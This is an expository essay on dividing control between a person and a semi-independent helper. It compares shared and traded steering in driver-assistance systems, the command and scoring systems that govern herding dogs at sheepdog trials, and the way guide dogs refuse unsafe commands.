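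Most owners in all four groups believed that their system stayed on when they steered, so they can't simply have been following what they knew about its design. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggests that drivers become less willing to intervene when they have to keep switching the assistance back on. This seems plausible, and steering that leaves the assistance on resembles riding, where a small correction doesn't end the horse's cooperation. Such cooperative steering is one of the features IIHS looks for when it rates these systems, according to its *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024).

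However, drivers can keep their hands on the wheel without paying attention. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports a month-long study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, which shares the steering with the driver. People were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using it than when driving without it, and some learned to do so while still passing its attention checks. There is also little evidence so far that partial automation prevents crashes. IIHS (2024) found no additional safety benefit in cars from BMW and Nissan, and Nissan is one of the two cooperative brands in the survey.

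### Should drivers share control or take turns?

For ten years, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated in front of their students whether driver and car should steer at the same time (shared control) or take turns (traded control). In their 2022 paper, Abbink argues for sharing, de Winter argues for trading, and Petermeijer tries to settle the matter.

Abbink argues that drivers should stay physically involved as long as they are legally responsible for correcting the automation at any moment. They can then feel, through forces on the steering wheel, what the automation is about to do, learn where it performs badly, and correct it without switching it off. He thinks traded control, in which the human and the automation take turns, works in aviation because pilots have more training and usually more time. He accepts that traded control is better for cars once manufacturers can take responsibility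 for what the car does.

A recent experiment gives him some support. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people overtook traffic in a driving simulator. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. With shared control, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time. With traded control, even a light push from the driver switched off the automatic steering, which returned after the driver had stopped pushing for more than a second.

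Drivers reacted faster with shared control than with traded control (p < 0.001) and kept a larger safety margin from the motorcyclist (p = 0.03). Their peak force was also lower. The researchers had expected less conflict too, but driver and automation pushed against each other about as much as with traded control. The more they pushed against each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them.

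George and colleagues call these results preliminary. The participants were all aged 23 to 36 and could only steer, because they had no pedals. The researchers also detected the driver's response slightly differently for each system, which could account for some of the difference in reaction times. The traded version lacked the warnings and takeover requests that a better system would have, so the experiment is better evidence about silent failures than about how well traded control can work.

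De Winter replies that keeping people involved also preserves their mistakes. He finds only modest gains from sharing control in ordinary driving. In one simulator study, drivers sharing control strayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the centre of a narrow lane, compared with 8.7 without help. They also drove faster, at 113.3 kilometres per hour rather than 105.7, which may have offset some of the safety benefit. He does not find the horse a reassuring model, because riding is difficult and dangerous.

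De Winter's best evidence comes from a simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues in which a car had to steer around a pedestrian. He assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of such emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. He calculates that in 1,000 emergencies, there would be 10 collisions if the automation acted alone. With shared control, there would be 55 if the automation pushed the wheel strongly and 228 if it pushed weakly, because drivers resisted correct steering or steered too little themselves.

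Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the comparison because they act when a human could not react in time. De Winter objects that this excludes the cases where automation does best. Both positions are reasonable, but the calculation has little bearing on ordinary driving, where the automation may fail in ways that an attentive driver could easily correct.

Petermeijer concludes that the choice depends on how complex the surroundings are and how much warning the driver gets. He thinks it plausible that shared control keeps drivers mentally engaged but finds little evidence that it does, and the Volvo study gives a reason for doubt. Traded control suits simple roads where the car can alert the driver early to take over or bring itself to safety. Mercedes-Benz, for example, introduced a system that let drivers read the news on certain motorway sections at up to 60 kilometres per hour,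 with ten seconds' notice before they had to take over. On a busy city street, nobody can know in advance how much time the driver will have, so Petermeijer would have drivers share the steering with the car, or at least keep their hands close to the wheel.

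## How a shepherd directs a herding dog at a distance

A shepherd can't physically take control of a distant dog, as a driver can by taking the wheel. The dog may be 400 yards away, where the shepherd can reach it only by sound. A whistle takes about a second to travel that far, and a running dog covers several metres in that time. Patricia McConnell, who competes with Border Collies, writes that handler and dog can barely see each other when they work 350 to 500 yards apart.

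Sheepdog trials are a good place to study this arrangement because their rules set out each stage of the work and how much help the dog should need. Most countries follow the format in the International Sheep Dog Society's *Rules for Trials* (2018). The society published a newer edition in 2025, so some details may have changed.

### One gather from start to finish

On the standard course, five sheep wait 400 yards from the post where the handler stands with the dog. The pair have 15 minutes.

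The dog first runs out to get behind the sheep, a move handlers call the outrun. The handler chooses a side and gives one command. The dog then runs in a curve shaped like one side of a pear, widest near the sheep to avoid disturbing them. It should stop at the point of balance, where it can push the sheep straight towards the first pair of gates. If the sheep have wandered, this point has moved too, and the dog may have to stop beside them or run well past the spot where they started. In a perfect outrun, the dog works all this out without a second command.

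The lift is the moment when the sheep start to move. The dog slows or stops, then approaches. The handler may say a word or two, but the dog has to judge how hard to press. The sheep may scatter if it rushes in or stay where they are if it hangs back.

During the fetch, the dog brings the sheep to the handler in a straight line, through gates seven yards apart. The handler can now see the sheep coming and corrects their line by telling the dog to move left or right. The dog decides how far to swing each time. If it swings too far, the sheep turn across the course and begin to zigzag.

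On the drive, the dog moves the sheep away from the handler around a triangle of about 450 yards, with two more pairs of gates. The dog depends more on the handler in this phase because it can't bring the sheep to a person it knows. McConnell describes dogs that get too far from the handler, seem to worry about losing the sheep, and circle around to bring them back. So the handler chooses the path, and the dog keeps the sheep walking along it.

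The handler may leave the post only when the sheep reach a ring 40 yards across. There, the dog comes in between the sheep and separates two of them, which handlers call shedding. It then reunites all five sheep and brings them to a nine-by-eight-foot pen. The handler stands at the open gate holding a rope, but may not push the sheep with the gate or help drive them from the ring. The dog has to bring them to the opening and position itself so that entering the pen is their easiest way to get away from it, and the handler then shuts the gate. Finally, back in the ring, the dog separates one sheep and keeps it away from the others.

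### A small vocabulary

Handlers at trials use dozens of calls and whistles, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Good Dog Knows What to Do*, but a few commands are enough for most of the work.

| Command | What the dog does | What the dog still settles |
|---|---|---|
| "Come-bye" | Circles the sheep clockwise | How wide to circle and how fast |
| "Away to me" | Circles the sheep anticlockwise | How wide to circle and how fast |
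| "Walk up" | Approaches the sheep directly | How close to come |
| "Steady" or "take time" | Slows down | The exact pace |
| "Lie down" or "stand" | Stops | Very little |
| "Get back" | Gives the sheep more room | How much room |
| "Look back" | Leaves these sheep and searches for others | Where to search |
| "That'll do" | Stops work and returns to the handler | The way back |

The two directions are relative to the sheep, not to the handler. A dog circling clockwise moves to the handler's right when it is on the far side of the flock and to the handler's left when it is on the near side. The dog doesn't need to know which way the handler is facing, but a beginner can mix up the commands.

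Even a simple command can be ambiguous. *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding as a Bio-inspired Swarm-Robotics Guidance Approach* defines "walk up" as approaching the nearest sheep but stopping before they flee, while *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* defines it as approaching to get them moving. Either could be right, depending on the sheep and what the handler has taught the dog.

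Handlers use whistles mostly because a whistle carries further than a voice. *Sex differences in the herding styles of working sheepdogs and their handlers* (Kydd and McGreevy, 2017) notes that wind, crowd noise and distance can all keep a spoken cue from reaching the dog. A whistle also reveals less of the handler's mood. *'Man-sheep-dog'* (Keil and Downey, 2012) reports that good handlers control their posture and the volume of their voice so that the dog doesn't respond to unintended signals. At sheepdog trials, judges count a whistle as a spoken command, so whistling gives no scoring advantage.

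Whistles are especially useful with two dogs. In a brace trial, one handler works a pair of dogs on ten sheep, with one dog on each side of the flock. If the dogs shared a whistle for "clockwise", both would start circling, so handlers usually train each dog to its own set of whistles. Later, one dog pens five of the sheep in an enclosure with a five-foot opening and no gate. It then guards the opening while the handler and the second dog pen the other five. During this time, the first dog works practically unsupervised, though its task hardly changes.

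### What the dog controls without orders

Sheep move away from the dog while trying to stay together, so the dog's position affects where they go. A closer dog puts more pressure on them, and a dog further to one side turns them towards the other. The shepherd calls "come-bye" to tell the dog which way to go round, but the right distance depends on how nervous the sheep are. The dog judges this by watching them and adjusts its distance as they react.

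The dog also looks for the point of balance without being told. At the trials Keil and Downey describe, the dog almost always moved to stay opposite the handler, with the sheep in between. The handlers called this "man-sheep-dog". Handlers can therefore steer the dog to some extent by where they walk. One handler interviewed by John Deere's magazine compared the best dogs to dancers, who step left when their partner does.

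Control of pace seems to come with experience. Kydd and McGreevy timed the behaviour of dogs in 60 YouTube videos of trials. Dogs in open trials, the higher level, stalked the sheep for an average of 7.8 seconds at a time, compared with 5.0 seconds for dogs in other trials (p = 0.002). They also began a chase less often, about once every 22 seconds instead of every 15 (p = 0.005). So the more advanced dogs moved more steadily and changed their way of moving less often. However, the owners had edited some of the videos, and the level of competition is only a rough guide to a dog's experience. Naturally steady dogs may also be more likely to reach open trials.

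*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* tested whether people do better when they leave these details to the helper. In virtual reality, participants had 90 seconds to move as many of 25 simulated animals as possible into a pen. In one condition, they steered the helper with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons for "flank left", "flank right", "drive" and "stop", and software worked out the path. To flank, for example, it measured how far the flock extended from its centre, added a safety margin, and moved the helper along an arc at that distance.

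Participants penned more animals when they used the commands, and they found the task less demanding. This supports the shepherd's way of dividing the work, at least where the software reliably keeps the right distance. The simulated animals all followed the same simple equations, so the helper never had to handle one that resisted.

### A rule for collecting and driving

Strömbom, Mann and colleagues (2014) showed in *Solving the shepherding problem* that a simulated dog can move a large flock without commands by following a very simple rule. The dog collects strays when the sheep are too spread out and drives the group once they are together.

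At each step, the dog works out the centre of the flock and finds the sheep furthest from it. If that sheep is beyond a threshold distance, the dog heads for a point just behind it, so that the sheep will run back towards the others. If every sheep is within the threshold, the dog heads for a point behind the whole flock, on the side away from the destination. The threshold is

f(N) = r × N^(2/3)

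where N is the number of sheep and r is the distance at which two sheep start to push apart, normally 2 metres in the simulations.

For a flock of 64 sheep, the threshold is 2 × 64^(2/3) = 32 metres. If one ewe is 40 metres from the centre, the dog goes to collect her, even if the other 63 are ready to move. Once she is within 32 metres, it goes back to driving. The radius of a perfectly round flock would grow only with the square root of the number of sheep, which gives 16 metres here. The larger power of two-thirds leaves room for long or lopsided flocks.

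The simulated dog also stands still whenever it is within 3r (6 metres) of any sheep. Strömbom and colleagues added this rule because the real dog they watched rarely went close to the flock. Going close tends to split the flock.

The simulated dog wove from side to side behind the flock without being programmed to, because sheep drifted out on one flank and then the other, and it went to fetch them. Working dogs also have to deal with straying sheep. In *Sequential Analysis of Livestock Herding Dog and Sheep Interactions*, a study of dogs in farm yards, single sheep broke away more than three times a minute, more often than the sheep did anything else the researchers recorded.

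Strömbom and colleagues compared the rule with a real dog by putting GPS loggers on 46 merino sheep and a trained Australian Kelpie. On each of three days, the dog brought the flock to the gate of a field after little more than the command "bring them home". The real dog and the simulated dog spent similar shares of their time driving and collecting, and both were most often about 10 metres from the centre of the flock.

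This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from three runs by one experienced dog. The researchers had also set some of the simulation's values to match real animals, including r, which they halved to 1 metre. Other rules might fit equally well. The agreement shows that a dog could manage with rules this simple, but it is only weak evidence of what the Kelpie was attending to.

The rule always worked if each sheep was drawn towards at least 53% of the others. With less attraction, the flock could split into groups that stayed apart. Strömbom and colleagues then tried a dog that dealt only with the 20 nearest sheep. It brought in all 201 sheep in 56 of 100 runs, and in many of the others it got stuck between two groups. They suggest that in practice an instruction could get the dog moving again. A person who can see both groups only needs to tell it which one to fetch first.

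Unpredictable sheep are also harder to herd. *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding as a Bio-inspired Swarm-Robotics Guidance Approach* describes simulations in which the sheep did not run directly away from the dog. The dog began to struggle once their direction varied with a standard deviation of 8 degrees. According to the review, a dog following Strömbom's rule also takes little care to avoid disturbing the sheep on its way to a new position, a problem that a trial dog solves with its wide outrun. Later models drop other assumptions. *Optimal Control Strategies for Multi-Agent Sheep Herding* (2025) mentions one in which the sheep don't flock and the dogs notice only nearby sheep.

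### Initiative and correction

A simulated dog always follows its rule, but a shepherd has to decide how often to interfere with a real one. Some trainers prepare for this by teaching the dog commands while also letting it learn, from working with livestock, how sheep, dog and person affect one another. They expect the trained dog to understand the livestock better than they do, and regard it more as an assistant than as a tool.

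Keil, who observed handlers in training and in competition, argues that person and dog form a single thinking system on the trial field. In this account, the handler judges where the sheep need pressure and how much, and uses commands to combine that judgment with the dog's speed and skill. The dog also influences the handler, who bases each command on how the sheep have just responded to the dog.

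A shepherd directs a distant dog in large part by watching the sheep. Keil and Downey found that handlers could often tell where the dog was from the flock's behaviour. If the sheep raised their heads and all stared the same way, the handler expected them to bolt in that direction and told the dog to back off or lie down. A handler named Basson told John Deere's magazine that it is simple to teach a dog left, right and stop, but hard for the handler to develop a feel for sheep.

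Shepherds sometimes want a dog to disobey a command, because the dog is closer and can see things they can't. Suppose a handler calls a dog in towards a flock, not knowing that two ewes are standing in a dip behind the flock. If the dog keeps going wide and brings out all the sheep, it has disobeyed, but it has done what the handler would have asked for with a better view. The handler finds this out within seconds, when the two extra sheep appear, whereas Patel, at the London crossing, had to rely on a passer-by.

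It is hard to recognise such a case before the outcome is known. Keil saw Whiskey hesitate over Damian's bad command and thought little of it. Damian recognised the hesitation as an objection, but he had given the bad command on purpose and knew the dog had a reason to object. A handler who believes the command is right may mistake the same hesitation for stubbornness and insist.

Guide dog schools teach refusal deliberately, but a herding dog's refusals seem to grow out of its experience with sheep. They are also harder to interpret, because a dog that ignores "come-bye" out of eagerness to chase looks, at first, much like one that has seen a ewe about to break away. A handler can risk waiting to see which it is, provided the dog will still stop when told.

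### Late commands, rough dogs and the stop

McConnell recalls always feeling too slow to turn the sheep back onto their line. An instructor named Alisdair said that timing wasn't the problem and that McConnell and the dog should slow down. He set out traffic cones to make the straight line easier to see and shortened the drive, and within minutes both were doing better. This is one person's account of one lesson, but the reasoning is sound. A command that arrives two seconds late does little harm when the sheep are walking, but if they are running, the dog may already need the opposite command.

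A handler who falls behind may try to catch up by giving more commands. This makes the dog rely on the handler's distant view instead of its own close one at just the wrong time, and gives it fewer chances to settle the sheep by itself. The dog may also stop listening. McConnell describes handlers calling and whistling to no effect while a worried dog speeds up or runs round to the wrong side.

Other dogs push too hard. They crowd the sheep, causing them to run or split up, and at worst grip (bite) them. The review *The Influence of Environmental and Genetic Factors and Training Background* describes herding as a modified form of hunting, and training and breeding have to keep the last part of the hunt out of it. They mostly seem to succeed, since the researchers in the farm yards recorded no bites. Some dogs also grip out of weakness, because they can't get the sheep to move in any other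 way.

The shepherd's main remedy for all these problems is the stop command, which overrides whatever the dog is doing and gives the sheep time to calm down and the handler time to think. But a stopped dog still affects the sheep. In the virtual reality study, animals near a stationary helper could keep moving away from it, and real sheep also respond to a dog that stands and stares at them. A dog stopped halfway through its outrun is on the wrong side of the sheep and may drive them off. Handlers therefore have to choose where to stop a dog as well as when. Similarly, stopping a software agent halfway through a change may leave the files in a worse state than before.

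The stop command also depends on the dog's obedience. A rider can still pull on a rein if the horse ignores cues from the seat, but a shepherd 400 yards away can only whistle again or start walking toward the dog. Because the most important safeguard in the partnership is the dog's habit of stopping on command, the handler has to be sure of that habit before sending the dog that far.

### How judges score independence and obedience

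The International Sheep Dog Society scores a run out of 110 points: 20 for the outrun, 10 for the lift, 20 for the fetch, 30 for the drive, and 10 each for the shed, the pen and the single sheep at the end. On the outrun, judges deduct points for every command after the first. They deduct less if the handler redirects a running dog than if the dog stops and needs a command to go on. But they must deduct more if the dog ignores a redirection than if it takes it. If the dog crosses to the wrong side on its way out, the pair lose at least 16 of the 20 points.

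The best dog needs no correction but accepts any it gets immediately. On the fetch, it should likewise need few commands but answer all of them at once. Handlers can also lose points for doing too much. The society complains that at the final separation far too many handlers cut off the sheep themselves while the dog lies back and watches, and it advises them to get out of the way.

No rule in sheepdog trials rewards a dog for ignoring a bad command. Judges consider how much of a mistake was the handler's fault and how much the dog's, and they are more lenient when the sheep are difficult. But handler and dog share one score, so the pair can lose points whether the dog obeys a bad command or rightly resists it. Resisting may still help the score indirectly, by keeping the sheep on their line.

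USBCHA, the association of Border Collie handlers in the United States, found the society's notes for judges vague and saw scores vary widely as a result, so it wrote its own guidelines, which set penalties for some of these faults. At the lift, a dog loses half a point to one point for each command after the first two. It loses one to five points if it is slow to move the sheep without commands, four to nine if it rushes in and splits them, and at least five if it grips because it can't move them, for which it may also be disqualified.

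Under these figures, a handler loses few points by stepping in. If a third command would certainly prevent a split, it is worth giving whenever the chance of a split is above one in four, even at the least favourable figures of one point for the command and four for the split. At the most favourable, half a point and nine, the threshold falls to one in 18. The first two commands carry no penalty. In cutting, where judges penalise even the first correction, the threshold was one in five. The difference makes sense because cutting is meant to show what a horse can do alone, while a sheepdog trial tests the pair.

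Gripping, or biting a sheep, is the fault that can end a run in disqualification. A disqualified pair lose all their points, including those for stages they had already finished. The society makes an exception for a dog that defends itself against an attacking sheep, unless the response is excessive, so judges have to decide why the dog bit as well as whether it did.

The hardest test of obedience comes in the society's championship final. The dog goes out about 800 yards to fetch ten sheep and brings them part of the way. The handler then tells it to leave them and go back for ten more, preferably ones it hasn't seen. Kingston Sheepdog Trials' *The Courses* calls this "the ultimate act of trust and obedience". The dog has to give up sheep it already controls because a person says there are others. The handler knows something the dog can't see, which is the reverse of the case of the ewes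 in the dip.

Sources disagree about how well this describes ordinary farm work. The society says its tests reflect a shepherd's daily tasks. But Lasserre, Ducreux and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretive Summary*, point out that the abilities that win trials are not always the ones a farm needs, and they tried out a different test on 460 young French Border Collies. The historian Bert Theunissen reports that many shepherds in Britain and elsewhere prefer another type of dog, and concludes that the trial collie is really bred for sport. A trial also lasts only 15 minutes and the handler watches throughout, whereas a shepherd who sends a dog over a hill to gather sheep cannot see most of what it does.

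## How a guide dog refuses an unsafe command

Guide dog schools teach dogs to resist bad commands, something sheepdog judges give no credit for. A blind handler may tell the dog to walk in front of a car or, in an example from The Seeing Eye, off the edge of an empty subway platform. The dog then has to stay where it is, and the handler has to work out why.

### Who does what on a walk

Hwang, Jung and colleagues interviewed 23 handlers, most with decades of experience, and five trainers for *Towards Robotic Companions* (2024). They call the handler's part orientation (knowing where you are and which way you are facing) and the dog's part mobility (moving safely). The dog also helps with orientation when it stops at a kerb, so the handler knows they have reached a street.

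One handler interviewed in *You Can Compare It to a Car* (Pietrowiak, 2025) described herself as the navigator and the dog as the driver.

The handler walks on the dog's right, next to its hindquarters, with the left hand on the harness handle. Because the handler is slightly behind, they can take one more step when the dog stops suddenly and end up beside its shoulders instead of in front of it. The handler gives commands by voice and hand signal, and the dog communicates through the handle by pulling, turning or stopping.

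A guide dog can refuse a "forward" command much more easily when the person waits for it to move first. *Cocreating guide dog partnerships* (Pemberton, 2019) examines lectures given to instructors in the 1930s by Jack Humphrey, head trainer at The Seeing Eye. Humphrey told them to say "forward" and give a hand signal, but to keep their feet still until they felt the harness pull. He considered a dog unsafe if it waited for the person to step first, because a blind person can't know when it is safe to start.

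After giving the command to cross a road, the handler waits for the dog to move, so the dog can refuse by standing still. If the handler stepped off while giving the command, the dog would have to drag them back from the road. The team moves only if both act, so they also stay safely on the pavement when the dog is confused or hasn't heard the command.

Once a guide dog and its owner are moving, neither leads all the time. In their 2001 study, Naderi and colleagues observed British and Hungarian guide dog owners on half-hour walks near their homes. They also set up an obstacle course, on which guide dogs led their blind owners and pet dogs led their blindfolded owners, and recorded which partner started each action. Both partners regularly started actions, but guide dogs were more likely than their owners to start avoiding an obstacle or stepping up. Neither partner usually kept the lead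 for more than a short run of actions. Most handovers in guide dog work are therefore small and routine, and a refusal is an unusual kind of handover.

The researchers saw some similarities between guide dogs and pets, and suggested that domestication selected dogs for this readiness to swap roles. That is possible, but the pets may also have learned it from years of living with people.

Affection seems to explain less of the difference in dogs' performance than one might expect. Naderi, Miklósi and colleagues (2002), in *Does dog-human attachment affect their inter-specific cooperation?*, compared guide dogs, police dogs and pets on an obstacle course. The groups performed differently but did not differ significantly in how attached the dogs were to their owners. Only one aspect of attachment, anxiety, was related to measures such as the number of mistakes. In the 1930s, the Seeing Eye's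 trainers believed that a dog's ability both to obey and to disobey depended on its emotional bond with its handler. The 2002 result is some evidence against that belief, although the study tested leading a person around obstacles rather than refusing a command.

### Where the term comes from

Pemberton credits The Seeing Eye with the term "intelligent disobedience", which was in use by 1936. The school opened in Nashville in 1929 and trained German shepherds, a breed Americans knew mainly as police dogs. Konrad Most, a leading German trainer of police and military dogs, demanded unconditional obedience from them, but a guide dog that obeyed this way would walk its handler into traffic if told to go forward.

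Humphrey's instructors therefore gave commands in a friendly tone, so that the dog would treat "forward" as a request to go forward if it was safe. A dog that stays at the kerb when crossing is unsafe is disobeying only if "forward" is taken literally.

The Seeing Eye still describes intelligent disobedience as the principle that sets its training apart, though other schools, such as the Israel Guide Dog Center, teach it too. Pemberton cautions that The Seeing Eye's manuals idealise what a dog could do.

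### One refusal from start to finish

Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues (2017) interviewed 63 guide dog owners in the UK by telephone for *She's a dog at the end of the day*. One owner recalled telling their dog to go forward across a main road on the way to the shops. The dog refused twice because a car was signalling to turn.

1. The team stops at the kerb, and the handler listens to the traffic until it seems safe to cross.
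2. The handler says "forward" and waits for the pull on the handle.
3. The dog notices the car and stands still. If the handler starts to walk anyway, the dog may block the way with its body.
4. The handler feels no pull. This could mean that the dog has noticed a danger, but also that it missed the command or is watching a pigeon.
5. The handler listens again and may feel ahead with a foot or a hand.
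6. When the road sounds clear, the handler repeats the command. If the dog still refuses, the handler can ask a passer-by or choose another place to cross.

In the British owner's case, the second "forward" also came too early. Repeating a command is safe only if the dog judges the road again each time. The sheepdog Whiskey held back from a bad command but gave in when the handler insisted. A guide dog that gave in the same way would protect its handler only from the first bad command.

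At the kerb, the dog can keep the team safe by refusing to start, but standing still can be wrong when they are already in the road and a car is approaching. The dog may then swerve, back up or hurry, and for a few seconds it chooses the path.

| | Refusing to start | Stopping while walking | Swerving, backing up or hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical place | Kerb or platform edge | Stairs, a hole or a blocked pavement | The middle of a road, with a car close by |
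| What the handler feels | No pull on the handle | The handle stops | The handle moves sideways, backwards or faster |
| What the handler does | Listens, checks and asks again | Feels ahead with a foot or hand | Follows first, then works out which way they are facing |
| Likely cost if the dog is wrong | A delay | A delay | Lost bearings, or a step towards another danger |

A handler can check a refusal before doing anything else but has to follow a swerve before checking it, so a swerve takes more trust and a mistaken one could do more harm.

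The dog does not choose a new destination in any of these cases. It only refuses one step at one moment. A handler who was walking to the dentist can continue there once the car has passed, or may decide to take another route or go home.

### When the dog has its own idea of where to go

Guide dogs sometimes change the destination, but this is a different kind of disobedience from refusing an unsafe command. After enough repetition, a dog learns its handler's usual routes and starts to turn without waiting for a cue. One handler told Hwang's team that on the walk of about four miles to a brother's house, the dog needs hardly any directions after the first street crossing. Two others said that their dogs had led them to a familiar grocery store when they wanted to go somewhere else, and that they had to say "No" firmly.

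Handlers often leave this habit uncorrected because, as one trainer explained, on some days they want the dog to go to the store. They accept an occasional wrong turn because they need to say very little on many other walks, though they remain responsible for knowing where they are. But one owner interviewed by Craigon's team complained that the dog "takes it upon himself to know where we're going".

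A guide dog may also follow its own interests. Magnus (2014), in *The role of trust in binding the perspectives of guide dogs*, retells Sheila Hocken's account of shopping with her guide dog. Each trip had to start at the pet shop and include the butcher's, and the dog was then happy to visit the other shops. Magnus also mentions dogs that lead their handlers to a place the dogs like while walking so normally that the handlers don't notice. Magnus considers whether this is deception, but grants that the handler may not have been paying attention.

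A handler may at first feel no difference through the handle between a dog pulling left around a hole and one pulling left towards a butcher's shop. Both dogs are departing from the command, but going around the hole protects the handler on the way to the chosen destination, while going to the shop replaces that destination and makes the handler no safer.

### What a stop tells the handler

A guide dog can warn its handler of a problem by stopping, but it can't tell the handler what the problem is. "They can't communicate why, but they just stop," one handler told Hwang's team. Most handlers in that study wished their dogs could tell them more about their surroundings, such as whether there were roadworks ahead, what colour a traffic light was, or whether the bus in front of them was the right one.

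Handlers who can't find a reason for the stop sometimes walk on, and some get hurt. Hwang and colleagues report accidents such as tripping off a kerb and falling into a pool. One trainer recalled a former client who died in the subway. The client heard a train, was sure it was hers and told her dog to board it, but the train was at another platform. She let go of the dog as she fell. The trainer, who had not supplied that dog, said it was not at fault, but it is unclear from the account whether the dog had tried to refuse. The accident does show how a real cue, here the sound of a train, can make a handler sure of something false.

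Handlers may also override their dogs because many refusals turn out to have no visible cause. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 20 of every 1,000 "forward" commands are unsafe, and that the dog refuses 95% of the unsafe commands and 5% of the safe ones. The dog would refuse 19 unsafe commands and carry out one (a missed refusal). It would also refuse 49 safe commands (false refusals). Of its 68 refusals, 72% would be false, even though the dog judges 95% of all commands correctly.

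A handler who always waits would accept 49 short delays to avoid 19 dangerous crossings, which is clearly worthwhile. But the handler would also find that there had been no danger nearly three times out of four, and might naturally grow impatient and start insisting. If the dog always gave in, the handler would lose all the protection it offers.

Schools can't simply make dogs as cautious as possible, because false refusals also matter. Christie Bane, a trainer whom Pietrowiak quotes, compares a dog that won't go forward when asked to a car without a "Drive" gear, and says that refusing defeats the purpose of having a guide dog.

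Some dogs stop at the top of a staircase and go down only on a special command that the handler uses for nothing else. A handler might say "forward" without knowing the stairs are there, but the special command shows that the handler has found them. Goodrich and colleagues had a similar idea for aircraft, in which the software would resist less once the pilot had clearly recognised the hazard. A special command works for stairs because a person who knows about them can walk down safely. It wouldn't work for a speeding car, which is just as dangerous to a handler who knows it is coming.

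### Learning to give up control

Huopalainen and Satama (2026) studied 13 assistance dog teams in Finland through observation, interviews and photographs in *He gives me everything all the time*. One participant had trained assistance dogs for 20 years as a sighted person before going blind. According to Optometry Times' *Research highlights guide dogs’ decision-making in supporting visually-impaired handlers* (2026), this person was used to being certain that a dog would follow a command, but now had to "relinquish control" to a dog responsible for guiding them.

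Other participants had never owned a dog and were unsure at first about relying on one, but they gave it more freedom as they trained and walked together. Huopalainen says in an Aalto University news release that the dog must also learn to trust the person. Popular Science's *Robots can't replace guide dogs* treats the study as evidence that dogs are better guides than robots, but the researchers studied only teams with dogs.

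New handlers also give wrong commands that intelligent disobedience can't catch, because the commands are safe to follow. One of Pietrowiak's interviewees found the first weeks so demanding that he would say "right, right" when he wanted to go left. If the street on the right is safe, the dog has no reason to refuse and can't know that he meant left.

Magnus argues that trust in a guide dog rests on two conflicting assumptions. The handler has to believe that the dog perceives and acts for itself, and also that it has taken on the handler's purpose. The dog is only a technical aid without the first belief, and the person and dog each pursue their own aims without the second. The handler most needs both to be true when the dog refuses a command, because the dog has to disobey the handler's words while still serving the handler's purpose.

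The owners Craigon's team interviewed also needed a dog to behave consistently before they could trust it. They could prepare for a predictable fault. One owner worried at first because the dog pulled towards other dogs and might lead the wrong way, but learned to control this by voice. Unpredictable behaviour was harder to live with because owners left home not knowing how the dog would behave that day.

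### How reliable is refusal?

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often guide dogs refuse unsafe commands, fail to refuse them, or refuse safe ones. Reliable traffic accident rates don't seem to exist either. The charity Guide Dogs said that one in four guide dog users in London had reported a collision between their dog and a cyclist, but later withdrew the claim and admitted that its information was incorrect, according to road.cc's *1 in 4 guide dogs in London have been struck*. Pemberton describes traffic accidents among The Seeing Eye's early teams as rare, but gives no count. After an accident, the school retrained the dog or the person, whichever needed it, and retired the dog if that failed.

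The best evidence comes from handlers' own accounts, and it is mostly favourable. When Craigon and colleagues asked owners for an example of pleasing behaviour, they praised safe conduct in traffic most. However, some said their dogs were unpredictable around traffic, which they attributed to fear, distraction or being close to home. All the owners had agreed in advance to take part in research, and all had a working dog at the time, so the study leaves out partnerships that had already failed, perhaps including those with the least safe dogs.

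Quiet vehicles are a known problem for guide dogs. One trainer told Hwang's team that a dog will stop for a hybrid or electric car that is very close or turning, but may misjudge one that is far away or approaching fast. Handlers also have trouble hearing these cars. Normally the handler listens while the dog watches, and each can catch some of the other's mistakes, but both can miss a fast electric car.

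Distraction is more common. Nearly every owner in the British study mentioned something that could draw their dog's attention, such as food, scents, people or other animals. In *Interference with the work of guide dogs in public* (2024), a survey of handlers, 78% said other dogs regularly interfered with theirs, and 36% reported aggressive physical contact. Interference can have lasting effects. In another survey by The Seeing Eye, 35% of respondents said an attack had worsened their dog's behaviour towards other dogs, most often by making it easily distracted.

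A distraction is more dangerous in the middle of the road than at the kerb. A dog staring at another dog at the kerb probably won't pull forward, and the team loses a few seconds, but in the middle of the road it may fail to notice a car.

Better figures would be hard to collect. A blind handler often can't tell whether a refusal was unnecessary, and may never learn that the dog should have refused if a driver brakes in time. Researchers would need a sighted observer or a camera to follow many teams for months, because dangerous commands are presumably uncommon. They could stage hazards instead, but a dog might behave differently than it would on a routine walk.

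### Does the dog understand the danger?

People who work with guide dogs often talk as if the dog understands what could happen. *See Spot Guide* (2024), a study of a robot guide, describes dogs that "reason beyond the commands" because they understand something about the surroundings that the handler does not. Humphrey wanted each dog to realise that it was the responsible guide.

A simpler explanation is that the dog has learned to stop at certain sights. Trainers reward it for standing still when a car approaches or the ground drops away, and after enough practice it does so without knowing what a collision would do to a person. One of Pietrowiak's trainers describes stopping at a crossing as something that becomes automatic, like pressing the pedals in a car. A handler in Hwang's study taught her dog to stop at cracks in the pavement, which suggests that a dog can learn a new cue for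 stopping much as it learned the old ones.

Refusals in traffic don't show which explanation is right, because both predict that the dog will stay at the kerb when a car is coming. Handlers' stories don't show it either. A participant in the Finnish study, who had been looking for some wool socks, described how the dog brought them and "said" that these were what the handler wanted. The handler supplied those words, and people may well do the same when they explain why a dog refused to cross.

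Hazards that threaten the person but not the dog are more informative. A dog can walk under a branch that would hit its handler in the face. Schools train dogs to deal with such obstacles, but only two of the 17 handlers who discussed them with Hwang's team were confident of avoiding them. The others described collisions with branches, signs, scaffolding and the side mirrors of trucks. Another handler's dog had trouble with the rope barriers in a bank queue because it could go under them.

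These failures suggest, but don't prove, that many dogs don't work out what an object would do to a taller body. Dogs naturally watch the ground, and one trainer said that light objects such as tree branches are harder for them to detect than poles. A dog might understand that a branch could hurt its handler and still not notice it in time. Similarly, the mistake with the fast electric car could be a misjudgment of its speed.

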